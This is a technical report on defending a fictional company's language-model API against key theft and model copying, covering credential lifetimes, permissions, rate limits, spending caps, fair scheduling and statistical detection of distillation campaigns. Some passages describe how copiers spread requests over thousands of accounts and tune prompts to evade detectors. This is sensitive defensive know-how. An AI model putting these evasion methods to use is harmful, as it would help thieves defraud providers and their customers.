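The thief uses the credential to run the company's server at full capacity. At 4,500 tokens a second, the server produces 16.2 million tokens an hour, worth $32 at $2 per million. The table excludes the price of the prompts.

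| | Key that lives 90 days | Credential that lives one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Longest possible use | 2,160 hours | 1 hour |
| Average time left when the thief copies it | 1,080 hours | 30 minutes |
| Average cost if nobody notices | about $35,000 | about $16 |
| Average cost if the customer cancels it after three days | about $2,300 | about $16 |

A thief who took over the whole server would be noticed within 45 days. One trying to avoid notice would use less per hour, which lowers the figures in both columns by the same factor. Either way, the key can be used for 2,160 times as long as the one-hour credential, but cancelling the key quickly removes much of the difference in cost.

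Thieves also pass stolen credentials to others before anyone uses them. Two days after the theft, the 90-day key still works in 98% of cases (88 days out of 90), but the one-hour credential has always expired.

A stolen credential can be expensive even if it expires within an hour. The thief who cost a victim nearly a million dollars in under eight hours was spending at least $120,000 an hour. Half an hour at that rate is about $60,000, so short-lived credentials also need a spending cap.

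These figures assume that the thief gets a single credential. If the thief takes over the customer's server and stays there, the platform keeps supplying new identity documents, and the thief can exchange each one for a new credential. An intruder who stays for 90 days can collect 2,160 one-hour credentials in a row, which is as good as having the 90-day key. On Bedrock the customer may not notice, because programs generate short-term keys on their own machines and AWS logs only the keys' use, not their creation.

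A thief who compromises the machine that issues credentials can do more damage than one who steals a customer's 90-day key, which exposes only that customer. The company would have such a machine if it replaced its customers' keys with signed credentials of its own. The machine would hold the private signing key, and the gateway would accept any credential with a valid signature. A thief who copied the signing key could forge credentials for any of the 200 customers without returning to the machine.

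The gateway can't recognise such a forgery from the credential itself. The company could check the gateway's records for credentials that don't appear in the issuing machine's records. It could also keep the signing key in a hardware security module, which signs on request without revealing the key. An intruder could then forge credentials only while they could still send requests to the module.

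Anthropic warns of a related problem when a permanent cloud password is enough to obtain the signed documents. Anyone who steals that password can get a new one-hour credential at any time, so the company has only replaced one permanent secret with another.

Recovery can also take more than an hour. OpenAI stores a copy of each provider's public keys for up to ten minutes, so a thief with a stolen signing key might still get a credential up to ten minutes after the provider withdraws the key, then use that credential for another hour. Disabling the provider in OpenAI's settings should stop new exchanges sooner.

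### What a caller may do once identified

Authorisation decides what an identified caller may do. The key in a customer's chatbot needs permission to send prompts to one or two models. It doesn't need permission to create other keys, read usage reports or turn on new services. Thieves with broad credentials have done several of these things.

OpenAI gives ordinary keys full permissions by default. *Assign API Key Permissions* lists "Restricted" and "Read Only" as alternatives, and the owner can choose one when creating the key or later. An administrator can also allow or block specific models for a project, according to *Admin APIs*. If a project is limited to a small, cheap model, a thief with one of its keys can't run up charges on the most expensive one.

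OpenAI's admin keys can't send prompts, and its workload credentials can't call the administrative endpoints. Anthropic's administrative interface accepts a personal or service account key only if the key isn't limited to a single workspace. An administrator's key without that limit might therefore both send prompts and manage the organisation, so a production program should have a key limited to one workspace.

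AWS customers can forbid the creation of long-term Bedrock keys or allow it only for chosen roles, but a carelessly written rule also blocks keys for two unrelated AWS services. Customers can also set a maximum lifetime for long-term keys. They can't block the creation of short-term keys, but they can forbid the use of either kind. When someone creates a long-term key in the Bedrock console, AWS attaches a standard set of permissions that covers not only the models but also encryption keys, user accounts, rented machines and the AWS Marketplace. AWS suggests narrowing these permissions if the program doesn't need them all.

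The fictional company could use four kinds of credential at its gateway:

| Credential | What it allows | What the gateway refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's key | Prompts to the models in the customer's contract | Creating keys, reading other accounts, and token probabilities unless the contract includes them |
| Customer's reporting key | Reading that customer's token counts | Sending prompts |
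| Company's monitoring credential | Reading load and error figures | Sending prompts or changing settings |
| Administrator's credential | Creating and cancelling keys, from the company's internal network | Sending prompts, and any use from the internet |

The last row requires a separate address for the gateway's administration pages. If customers and administrators share an address, a flaw in the permission check can give a customer administrator access, as happened in LiteLLM.

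### Letting only the gateway reach vLLM

The gateway enforces all these permissions, so an attacker who can connect directly to vLLM bypasses them. The company can prevent this with a Kubernetes network policy, a rule about which pods may connect to which others. The policy selects the vLLM pod, allows connections to port 8000 from the gateway's pods, and refuses the rest. That also closes the gRPC and PyTorch ports to other pods, even if nobody knows they are open. A separate network plugin enforces these policies. If the plugin doesn't support them, Kubernetes still accepts the policy, but it has no effect.

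This takes a minute to test. A request to `/invocations` on the vLLM server from another pod in the cluster should get no answer. The same request sent from outside through the gateway should get an error.

Both tests are necessary because a network policy filters traffic by address and port but not by path, so it would let the gateway forward a customer's request to `/pause`. The gateway's own list of permitted paths has to block that request.

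Blocking outgoing connections from the vLLM pod helps prevent weight theft, and it also helps if callers can supply links to images. The vLLM project warns that such callers may make the server fetch internal addresses, including the metadata service that gives cloud machines their credentials. The company's model reads only text, but the company might later add one that reads images.

An attacker who takes over the gateway can get past all of these rules. The company can still limit the damage by giving the gateway a vLLM key and no credentials for the weight storage or for Kubernetes.

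### Checking customers when they sign up

API keys, IP allowlists and per-model permissions don't stop someone who opens a paid account to copy a model, because their requests pass all three checks. The provider has to check at sign-up whether the person or company is real and whether it already has other accounts.

OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* states that a new customer must confirm a phone number to create a first API key, but not for later ones. To use certain models and features, a person may also have to photograph a physical government ID and take a selfie, and a business may have to supply registration documents, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. The rule was looser in 2025, when one ID could verify an organisation every 90 days (Singh, 2025). If every account had to be verified, a reseller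 with 20,000 accounts would have needed about 5,000 IDs a year under the 2025 rule and would need 20,000 now.

Identity checks work mainly by making banned accounts expensive to replace. Anthropic described in February how a new fraudulent account replaced each one it closed. Suppose that a false identity costs the copier $50, an invented figure. If the provider closes the account after 670 exchanges, the average in Anthropic's February numbers, the identity adds 7.5 cents to the cost of each answer. That is 75 times the 0.1 cents that the fictional company charges for a 500-token answer. If the account survives for 50,000 exchanges, the identity adds only 0.1 cents per answer. An ID check therefore does little unless the provider also finds copiers quickly.

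People trying to copy a model look for the access route with the weakest checks. Anthropic tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and startups because fraudsters used those most. Copiers can also get access through other companies' platforms. *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) describes how sellers mass-create free AWS accounts and resell the access to Claude. Someone who steals a verified customer's credential also gets past the verification.

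Identity checks take up honest customers' time, reduce their privacy and sometimes deny them access. In the forum post *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a long-time customer complains that OpenAI refused the account without a reason or a second chance, even though a contractor had confirmed that the ID was genuine. Another user, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical card and then found that the organisation couldn't try again. Two complaints can't show how often this happens, but they are consistent with OpenAI's rules, which don't let staff override or explain a result. Refused customers keep their existing access but can't use what the check protects.

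Anthropic's process seems more forgiving. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, customers get several attempts and can then ask staff for help. An outside company, Persona, holds the ID photos and selfies, and Anthropic can view them there when reviewing an appeal. This keeps the images off Anthropic's systems but gathers many people's documents in one place, which worries the privacy advocates quoted in ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

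The fictional company has an easier job than either of them. With 200 business customers, someone can look up each customer's registration number, call back on a published phone number, and ask what the model is for. A copier could still pass these checks by setting up a real business, or get around them by buying access from a customer who had passed.

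## Rate limits, token budgets and spending caps

Authentication doesn't stop an attacker who has a working stolen key or one who copies the model through a paid account. Rate limits cap how much each caller can use in a given period, though they don't keep these attackers out. How well they work depends on what the gateway counts and how easily an attacker can get another account after reaching a limit.

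### The token bucket

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes the token bucket method that limits its commercial API. The tokens in the bucket are units of allowance, not the tokens a language model reads and writes, so it is clearer to call them credits. Each customer has a bucket that holds at most B credits, and the gateway adds r credits a second until the bucket is full. Each request uses credits, and the gateway refuses a request that the bucket can't cover, normally with HTTP error 429.

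Suppose that B is 10, r is 1 per second, and every request costs one credit:

| Time | Credits in the bucket | Requests that arrive | Accepted | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 seconds | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 seconds | 10 (16, but the bucket is full at 10) | 3 | 3 | 7 |

In any period of T seconds, the gateway accepts at most B + r × T requests, because the bucket holds at most B credits at the start and gains at most r × T before the end. The maximum is 30 for these 20 seconds and 86,410 for a whole day, so B limits bursts and r limits sustained use.

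A simpler method is to count usage in fixed windows and reset the count at the start of each one. LiteLLM's *[Beta] Separate ITPM / OTPM Rate Limits* describes counters that reset every minute. The weakness is that a customer can send a burst on each side of a reset. With a limit of 600 requests a minute, they can send 600 at 12:00:59 and another 600 at 12:01:01, or 1,200 in two seconds. A bucket with a capacity of 600 and a refill rate of 10 a second would accept 620 in those two seconds. It could still accept 1,200 over a full minute, but the operator can reduce that by shrinking the bucket without changing the refill rate. With a capacity of 50, a customer can send at most 70 requests in two seconds and 650 in a minute.

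Small buckets annoy customers whose work comes in bursts. Anthropic warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, so a program that sends five at once can get an error even if it sends nothing else that minute.

### What to count

A limit on requests per minute does not protect the fictional company's GPU memory, because a caller can fill it by keeping three very long requests running while sending fewer than one a minute.

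Commercial services therefore count tokens too. Anthropic sets separate limits per minute for requests, input tokens and output tokens. For Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. Input read from a cache doesn't count toward the input limit, since it takes little new computation. A customer whose prompts are 80% cached can therefore send 10 million input tokens a minute.

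Amazon Bedrock's older endpoint combines input and output tokens in a single quota. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, each output token has a weight of 5, 10 or 15 for Claude models, depending on the version. Envoy AI Gateway, an open-source gateway, lets the operator write a formula for counting tokens. The example in its documentation, *Usage-based Rate Limiting*, counts a cached input token as 0.1 and an output token as 1.5.

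Weights like these still miss most of the difference between an ordinary request and the longest one. The company spends about 0.14 milliseconds of GPU time on each prompt token and 90 milliseconds on each decoding step. Requests share a step roughly in proportion to the memory they occupy, and the memory holds about 400,000 tokens when full, so a request with I input tokens and O output tokens takes about

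GPU-seconds = 0.00014 × I + 0.00000023 × O × (I + O)

| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | All tokens | Tokens, with output counted 5 times | GPU-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,500 | 500 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0.95 |
| Long prompt | 127,500 | 500 | 128,000 | 130,000 | 33 |
| Long prompt and long answer | 120,000 | 8,000 | 128,000 | 160,000 | 252 |

The longest request takes about 265 times as much GPU time as the ordinary one, but its weighted token count is only 27 times as large. Whatever weight the operator gives an output token, the ratio between the weighted counts stays between 16 and 34, because GPU time depends on the length of the conversation multiplied by the length of the answer, and a weighted sum of tokens can't reproduce that.

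A cap on concurrent requests, which LiteLLM also offers, has a similar problem. A cap of three would block a customer with 20 employees using a chatbot at once, yet still allow the three long requests that fill the server.

The company could measure each customer's bucket in GPU-seconds instead of tokens. Suppose each bucket holds 300 GPU-seconds and refills at 0.2 a second, which is 5% of what the company's four GPUs supply. A customer can then send about 13 ordinary requests a minute indefinitely. Someone who sends only the longest requests gets one immediately and then about one every 21 minutes. This is a much better defence than counting tokens, but customers will find it harder to predict when they will hit the limit. The company can also keep ordinary token limits and charge more for, or refuse, requests that combine a long prompt with a long answer.

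### Reserving tokens before the answer exists

The gateway can count the tokens in a prompt, but the length of the answer is unknown until the model finishes. If the gateway waits until then to deduct the request from the customer's budget, a hundred requests can start before it has counted any of them.

LiteLLM deals with this by holding back an allowance in advance:

1. It estimates the input tokens and works out the longest answer the request could produce, usually from the maximum that the client set.
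2. It subtracts both from the customer's remaining allowance for that minute, and refuses the request if there isn't enough.
3. When the answer is complete, it replaces the estimates with the real counts and returns the difference.
4. If the request fails, it returns everything.

In LiteLLM's worked example, a model has a limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute and the client sets no maximum output length. LiteLLM reserves a quarter of the limit, or 25,000 tokens, for the request. The answer is 150 tokens long, so LiteLLM releases the other 24,850 when it finishes. Until then, only four such requests can run at once, even if their answers are short. If clients set a maximum of 1,024 tokens, 97 requests can run at once.

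The estimate can also be too low. The model in the example can generate up to 32,768 tokens per request, so four requests without a maximum could produce about 131,000, or 31% over the limit. LiteLLM counts the excess against the minute in which the answer finishes, so the customer has a smaller allowance afterwards.

Spending limits work the same way. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the gateway reserves the highest possible cost of a request and later replaces it with the actual cost. Suppose a customer of the fictional company has 50 cents left and sends a hundred of the longest requests at once, each costing 7.6 cents. Without reservations, the gateway checks each request against the full 50 cents, so all of them run and the customer spends $7.60. With reservations, six run and the gateway refuses the rest.

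Envoy AI Gateway reads the token counts from the model's response, so it can deduct them from the budget only afterwards. Usage can therefore exceed the budget by as much as the number of concurrent requests times the token count of the largest one. This is acceptable if the operator also caps concurrency, and it avoids rejecting customers' requests based on a maximum length that the answers never reach.

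Amazon's older Bedrock endpoint reserves the input plus the maximum output and applies the output weight only later. In one AWS example, a request with a maximum output of 32,000 tokens reserves 36,000 and ends up using 9,000. With a maximum of 1,250, the same request reserves 5,250 but still uses 9,000. This second reservation is much lower than the final figure, although AWS describes it as slightly higher. Leaving the weight out of the reservation can let too many requests start, although AWS periodically corrects the count while the answer is being written.

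Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them and reserves none in advance, so setting a high maximum doesn't use up any of the customer's quota. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, Amazon's newer endpoint reserves the maximum against the input quota and counts output as the model produces it. If the output quota runs out, the model stops in the middle of the answer.

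Enforcing a budget also depends on the software that tracks spending. LiteLLM needs a database to track each key's spending. Without one, it logs a warning at startup and lets requests exceed the overall budget. It also keeps a running total in Redis, an in-memory store. If Redis restarts from an old copy, the total may be too low and a key can overspend. An operator can configure LiteLLM to check the database as well and to refuse requests when it can't verify the total from either source, but then an outage of both blocks every customer who has a budget.

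LiteLLM skips budget checks for any model with a price of zero, so that customers who have used up their budgets can still use free models. An operator might well enter zero for a model that runs on the company's own GPUs, because nobody bills the company per token. That would disable every spending cap on the model.

### Sharing a busy server between customers

The fictional company can't guarantee the limits suggested above to everyone at once. Two hundred customers using 0.2 GPU-seconds a second each would need 40 GPU-seconds a second in total, and the server supplies four. An equal share of 0.02 would hold each customer to a sustained rate of about one ordinary request a minute, even at night when the GPUs were idle. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, likewise criticize limits on requests per minute for holding back heavy users while capacity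 goes unused.

Overselling works as long as most customers are quiet. When they aren't, requests queue, and vLLM by default takes them in order of arrival. A customer who queues a thousand requests then delays everyone who comes later. Sheng and colleagues proposed the Virtual Token Counter (VTC) to prevent this. The scheduler keeps a counter for each customer and works as follows:

- When memory becomes free, it starts the oldest waiting request of the customer with the lowest counter.
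- It adds the prompt's tokens to that customer's counter straight away.
- After each step of the model, it adds a fixed amount for every new output token. With the company's prices, that would be four units, against one for an input token.

The counter goes up as the answer grows, so the scheduler doesn't need to know the answer's length in advance. It also never leaves a GPU idle for the sake of fairness, so if only one customer has requests waiting, that customer can use the entire server.

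VTC has to correct for customers who have been away. Suppose A has worked all morning and has a counter of 900,000, while B returns from a break with a counter of 100,000. Without a correction, B could keep A waiting until B had used 800,000 units. To stop customers from saving up unused time, VTC raises a returning customer's counter to the lowest one among the customers already waiting, here 900,000.

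Sheng and colleagues proved that two customers who always have requests waiting receive nearly the same service, however long they compete. The difference is at most

2 × max(w_p × L, w_q × M)

where w_p and w_q are the weights of input and output tokens, L is the longest prompt and M is the number of tokens that fit in memory. For the company, with a longest prompt of 128,000 tokens, this is 2 × 4 × 400,000, or 3.2 million units. That equals 800,000 output tokens, about three minutes of work at 4,500 tokens a second. A customer who floods the server for a month gets at most three minutes more of it than another customer who is also always waiting.

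VTC would weaken the attack with three long requests but not prevent it. It doesn't interrupt running requests, so the three would still fill the memory for about three minutes. But they would add 456,000 units to the attacker's counter, so if all counters started equal, each waiting customer could run about 83 ordinary requests before the attacker got another turn. Counting GPU-seconds instead of tokens would raise this to about 800, and the general version of VTC allows any usage formula that increases with the number of tokens.

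*Equinox* (2025), a proposed successor, starts from the problem that the same number of tokens can use very different amounts of hardware, depending on whether they come from many short requests or a few long ones. Equinox gives each customer two counters, one for the service the customer experiences and one for the resources used, but a scheduler can't know either figure in advance.

Even if service is fair over an hour, a particular request can still wait a long time. Sheng and colleagues also give an upper limit on how long a customer with nothing running may wait. For the company, with all 200 customers active and the server running at 4,500 tokens a second, this limit is almost ten hours. Real waits would be far shorter, but the guarantee is of little use to somebody using a chatbot.

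Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, measured how long a customer waits when the only other customer is very demanding. The first token took 3.2 seconds under their own system, FairInference, about 90 seconds under VTC (28 times as long), and about three and a half minutes under the inference server SGLang with no fairness mechanism (66 times as long). The gaps between later tokens were longer under VTC than under plain SGLang.

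FairInference sets a deadline for each token by calculating when it would arrive if the customer had a fixed fair share of the GPUs, then adding a tolerance that the operator chooses. It may also protect part of a low-usage customer's cached data, which the server would have to recompute if heavy customers pushed it out of GPU memory. The comparison comes from the system's own developers and included only two customers, so the ratios may not carry over to a server with 200 customers.

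Operators often don't switch on fairness between customers. Red Hat's *Managing mixed workloads with priority queuing* warns that the default policy ignores which customer sent a request, so one customer can starve others of the same priority. The administrator has to select a round-robin policy, which serves customers in turn. *Flow Control*, from llm-d, an open-source project for serving models on Kubernetes, explains such a default by the effect on total output. When the server is full, strict turns lower output because the scheduler can't choose the requests that batch well or reuse cached text.

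Fair scheduling gives an attacker with several accounts several shares of capacity. It also doesn't stop a patient attacker from copying the model, because VTC gives idle capacity to any client that has requests waiting.

### Stolen keys and spending caps

The thief who supplied the reseller Jet Night made about 17 calls a second at $2 each for nearly eight hours. Typical request limits would not have slowed the theft. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 67 requests a second for Claude Opus 5.5, four times the thief's rate. A limit of 60 requests a minute would have reduced the theft to 28,800 calls, which would still have cost $57,600.

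A spending cap addresses the loss directly. At that thief's pace of roughly $2,100 a minute, these caps would last:

| Cap | Time until the thief reaches it |
|---|---|
| $500 a month (Anthropic's Start tier) | 14 seconds |
| $1,000 a month (Build tier) | 29 seconds |
| $5,000 a day | 2.4 minutes |
| $200,000 a month (Scale tier) | 96 minutes |

A daily cap limits the loss to the cap times the number of days on which the thief can use the key. LiteLLM resets daily budgets at midnight UTC, so a thief who starts at 23:50 on Friday and continues until somebody cancels the key on Monday morning can use four daily budgets, or $20,000 at $5,000 a day. LiteLLM allows several caps on one key, for example $10 a day and $100 a month. The daily cap keeps one night of abuse from using up the monthly budget, and the monthly cap limits the loss from a theft that nobody notices.

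For one of the fictional company's customers, a daily cap of $50 would limit a three-day theft to between $150 and $200, instead of about $2,300.

A spending cap also stops the owner. When an organisation reaches its monthly cap, Anthropic refuses its requests until the first day of the next month, unless it gets a higher limit sooner. An attacker who only wanted to disable a company's chatbot could steal a key and spend the budget. Anthropic lets customers divide an organisation into workspaces with their own limits, so a stolen key from a test project needn't take down the main product. The default workspace, however, can't have its own spending limit.

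Rate limits help against sudden bursts, such as the nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes in the CrowdStrike case that Business Standard describes. A bucket that holds 4,000 requests and refills at 4,000 a minute would have accepted at most 12,000 of them.

Caps on individual keys fail if the thief can create new keys. Google's "burn and rotate" thief got around rate limits this way while watching the victim's billing page, according to TechRadar. The cap has to cover the whole organisation, and the credentials that programs use must not have permission to raise it. An open vLLM server has no caps, because its requests never pass through the gateway.

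### Copying spread over many accounts

A copier can divide the work so finely that each account looks like a light user:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese companies, reported by Anthropic in February 2026 | 16 million | 24,000 | about 670 in total |
| Alibaba on its busiest days | nearly 3 million a day | over 3,500 | up to about 860 a day |
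| Moonshot's relayed customer questions | almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | about 56 in ten days |
| Attempts to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning, July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | over 4,000 users | about 4 in two days |

Under the rate limits of Anthropic's lowest standard tier, one account could send 670 requests to Claude Opus 5.5 in about ten seconds. If Anthropic allowed every account just ten requests a day, programmers who use Claude would reach the limit soon after starting work, but 24,000 accounts could still send 240,000 requests a day and collect 16 million answers in 67 days. Only Alibaba's accounts sent enough requests for a daily limit to catch them, and a programmer's coding agent can easily send as many.

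In experiments with real chat records, Khilar (2026, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*) hid 50 accounts that were copying a model among ordinary users. Together these accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, which matched the ordinary users' volume. Tests that examined accounts one at a time caught at most 1% of these campaigns.

Rate limits can still make copying a model more expensive if the provider also closes the attacker's accounts, because each false identity then yields fewer answers. If a false identity costs $50 (an assumed price) and its account survives for two weeks, that cost adds about 3.6 cents to each answer under a limit of 100 requests a day, and about 0.36 cents under a limit of 1,000.

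Some copying programs respond to rate limits by using one key until the provider returns error 429 and then switching to the next. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, found that this switching leaves patterns in request timing that can link the accounts. A copier can avoid those patterns by assigning each worker program its own key. When limits were tight and the copier could run only a few requests at once, doing so reduced throughput to 55–61% of what it would otherwise have been.

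### Limits on organisations, payment methods and networks

If attackers can easily create accounts, the provider can apply limits to something harder to replace. Anthropic sets its limits for a whole organisation, so a customer can't raise them by creating more keys or workspaces, and a copier needs more organisations. Anthropic also starts many new organisations on an "Evaluation" tier with lower limits, which rise automatically as the organisation builds a history. These lower limits affect copiers who keep losing accounts, because their replacement accounts are always new, but they also restrict honest startups that want to launch a product in their first week.

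Payment methods are harder to replace than email addresses. In the DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic reported in February, accounts shared payment methods, so a limit per payment method would have affected them together. But honest customers share cards too. A company with 500 programmers might pay for all of them with one card. If each sends 200 requests a day through a coding agent, the company makes 100,000 requests a day on that card. A limit of 1,000 requests a day per card would block the company at 1% of its normal use, but someone copying the model could still collect 16 million answers in 90 days with 178 cards.

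Network addresses are worse for this purpose. Everyone at a university may reach the provider through a few shared addresses. If 5,000 students each send ten requests a day, the total is 50,000, more than the entire Moonshot relay sent on an average day. A copier, meanwhile, can spread requests over many rented addresses. Khilar's chat records identify users only by a scrambled address, so they merge people who share one.

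According to Anthropic, the resellers behind the February copying campaigns also spread their traffic across its API and other companies' clouds that offer Claude. A limit on Anthropic's API doesn't count requests sent through another company's cloud unless the two companies share records.

Any group limit will restrict some honest customers, because they behave so much like copiers. A company that tests a model on a standard set of mathematics questions from ten accounts sends much the same queries as a distiller, and Khilar's monitor flagged simulated tests of this kind about as often as real copying. Companies also split large jobs among several of their own keys, as copiers do. It is reasonable to ask such customers to request a higher limit, and Anthropic's console has a button for this. Someone still has to decide which requests to grant, and a copier posing as a business can also submit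 one.

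## Finding copiers and key thieves in API traffic

A provider that could recognise a copier or a key thief would close that account without affecting other customers. It has to identify them from its own records, because both attackers hold valid credentials and their individual requests look ordinary.

### What a usage log holds

The fictional company's gateway writes a record for every request:

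| Field | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Account and API key | Customer 117, key ending in 4f2a | Who pays |
| Network address | A data centre in Frankfurt | A caller who has moved, or accounts that share a machine |
| Payment method | A scrambled card number | Accounts with the same payer |
| Model and settings | The 70-billion-parameter model, at most 1,000 tokens | A switch to an expensive model or unusual settings |
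| Token counts | 3,500 in, 500 out | The cost and the kind of work |
| Timing | 09:14:07 to 09:14:11 | Working hours, or accounts that start and stop together |
| Client details | Name and version of the calling program | Accounts that run the same unusual software |
| Prompt and answer | The text, if the company keeps it | The subject, and wording that many accounts repeat |

The company looks for a stolen key by checking whether an account's behavior has changed. It has to compare accounts with each other to find a large copying campaign, because the campaign makes many accounts behave alike.

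### One account that changes its behaviour

Suppose customer 117 uses 1.2 million tokens on an average day, with a standard deviation of 0.2 million. A thief who adds 5 million tokens pushes the total 25 standard deviations above the average, which will trigger even the simplest alert, but one who adds 0.3 million raises it by only 1.5, which looks like a busy day.

Averaging helps detect the second thief. If the days vary independently, the average of 14 days has a standard deviation of only about 0.05 million, so the extra 0.3 million is more than five standard deviations. However, the company would notice the theft two weeks late.

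A customer who launches a new product causes the same rise, so the other fields are needed to tell a launch from a theft. The extra traffic from a launch usually comes from the customer's existing servers, while a thief is likely to call from a new network. If the key has gone to a reseller, the account may suddenly send prompts in many languages on unrelated subjects.

The subject of the prompts can reveal a stolen key even when the volume doesn't. Anthropic describes extortionists, suspected affiliates of a group called ShinyHunters, who used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and to work on a web shop for stolen payment cards. Their token counts might not have stood out on a busy account.

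If the company suspects that customer 117's key was stolen, it can call the customer and ask whether the new traffic is theirs. The customer also wants the theft stopped and has good reason to answer honestly, whereas a copier would probably lie.

### From image queries to chat prompts

Research on detecting copiers began with image classifiers. In 2019, Mika Juuti and colleagues published PRADA, which measures how far each new image is from the nearest earlier one that the same account sent. For ordinary photographs, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Copying programs of the time made new images by slightly altering old ones, so their distances bunched together. PRADA raised an alarm when the distances no longer fit a bell curve, and in the main tests it detected every attack without a false alarm.

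That success didn't carry over to text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) ran PRADA's original procedure on prompts, and it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of copiers. A flagged account was therefore slightly less likely to be a copier than one picked at random. SEAT, a later method for images, did little better, flagging 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of copiers.

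Their own detector, published in June 2026, doesn't judge single prompts or single distances. It checks whether a whole batch of prompts differs from past traffic:

1. A small language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The program collects a window of 1,500 new prompts and draws 1,500 old ones from traffic that the provider believes to be honest.
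3. It gives every pair of prompts a similarity between 0 and 1, which falls as the distance between their embeddings grows.
4. It combines the averages into one score, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD², and flags the window if the score is above a threshold.

The score is

MMD² = (average similarity among the old prompts) + (average similarity among the new prompts) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

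If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, all three averages are about equal and the score is about zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.3 among honest prompts, 0.6 among a copier's templated prompts, and 0.2 between honest prompts and the copier's. A window full of the copier's prompts then scores 0.3 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Mixing in honest prompts hides the copier very quickly, because the score falls with the square of the copier's share:

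| Copier's share of the window | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.00125 |

Random variation in the score is roughly inversely proportional to the window size, so the provider needs about four times as many prompts to find a copier with half the share.

Setting the threshold requires no examples of attacks. The researchers compared honest batches with each other 1,000 times and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, which should flag 5% of honest windows. The program flagged 5.3% when it compared each window with a single old batch. Averaging the score over 20 old batches made it steadier and reduced the rate to 0.3%.

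### How well the detector works

The researchers used fourteen pairings of a copier's prompts with honest ones, taken from four published copying methods. They also adapted six older methods to the same windows. The best of those on diluted attacks was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far each prompt lies from the centre of honest traffic. The table gives the share of windows that each method flagged:

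| Method | Honest traffic only | 5% copier | 10% copier | 25% copier | 100% copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Window size affects detection as much as expected from the formula above. In a test on five of the pairings, the detector flagged 74.4% of windows with a 5% copier share when each window held 1,500 prompts, and 1.2% when each held 100.

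The 0.3% is probably too optimistic for a real service. The honest windows were drawn at random from the same collection as the old traffic, so they were bound to resemble it. A window from one real customer would not, because each customer has its own subject matter. A hospital's 1,500 prompts, for example, will mostly concern medicine and will differ from average traffic much as a copier's do. Two of the four copying methods were also unusually easy to detect, because they sent text derived from Wikipedia to models built for narrow tasks such as sorting film reviews.

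A copier can try to evade the detector by choosing prompts that look more like honest ones. The researchers tested two ways of doing this on film reviews. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70% with one and 78% with the other, but it stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more. The evasion also reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

The tests did not cover copiers who reword their prompts or imitate honest traffic more closely, long conversations, or requests in which the model uses tools, and they covered only some languages. The hardest case for the method is a company that relays its own customers' questions, as Anthropic says Moonshot did. If those questions have the same mixture of subjects as honest traffic, the score averages zero, and no window is large enough to detect the copying.

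The detector also depends on the old traffic being honest. When the researchers hid copiers' prompts in 5% of the old collection, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows and only 0.3% of windows with a 5% copier share, because a little copying now looked normal and honest traffic looked unusual. If rivals have been copying a provider's model since 2024, the provider can't easily be sure that its records are clean.

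### Many accounts acting as one

A single account in a large campaign often sends too few requests to fill a window. One of Alibaba's accounts, at up to 860 requests a day, would fill it in under two days, but one of the accounts in the Moonshot relay, at 56 requests in ten days, would need about nine months. The provider therefore has to work out which accounts belong together, then examine their prompts as one stream.

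Investigators can start with a few suspicious requests and search for others with the same features. In July, OpenAI found its cluster of 15,000 suspicious users by searching for prompts related to the first extraction requests, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Anthropic linked the 3,500 accounts in the Alibaba campaign because they all sent the same fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, as Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports.

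A shared prompt is good evidence that accounts are linked only if no public program sends it. Every copy of a popular coding tool may send the same long instructions, even though its users are otherwise unrelated. Rarity matters for the other fields too, so a shared payment card is stronger evidence than a shared network address.

Timing can link accounts that share nothing else. Suppose each account starts work at a random minute within a 12-hour day. Two unrelated accounts start in the same minute on three consecutive days with a probability of one in 373 million, but a million accounts make 500 billion pairs, so about 1,300 pairs would match by chance. Over five days, the probability falls to about one in 190 trillion, and even one chance match among all the pairs becomes unlikely. Legitimate programs often start on the hour, though, so the provider has to ignore those times or it will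 link thousands of companies that run a job at midnight.

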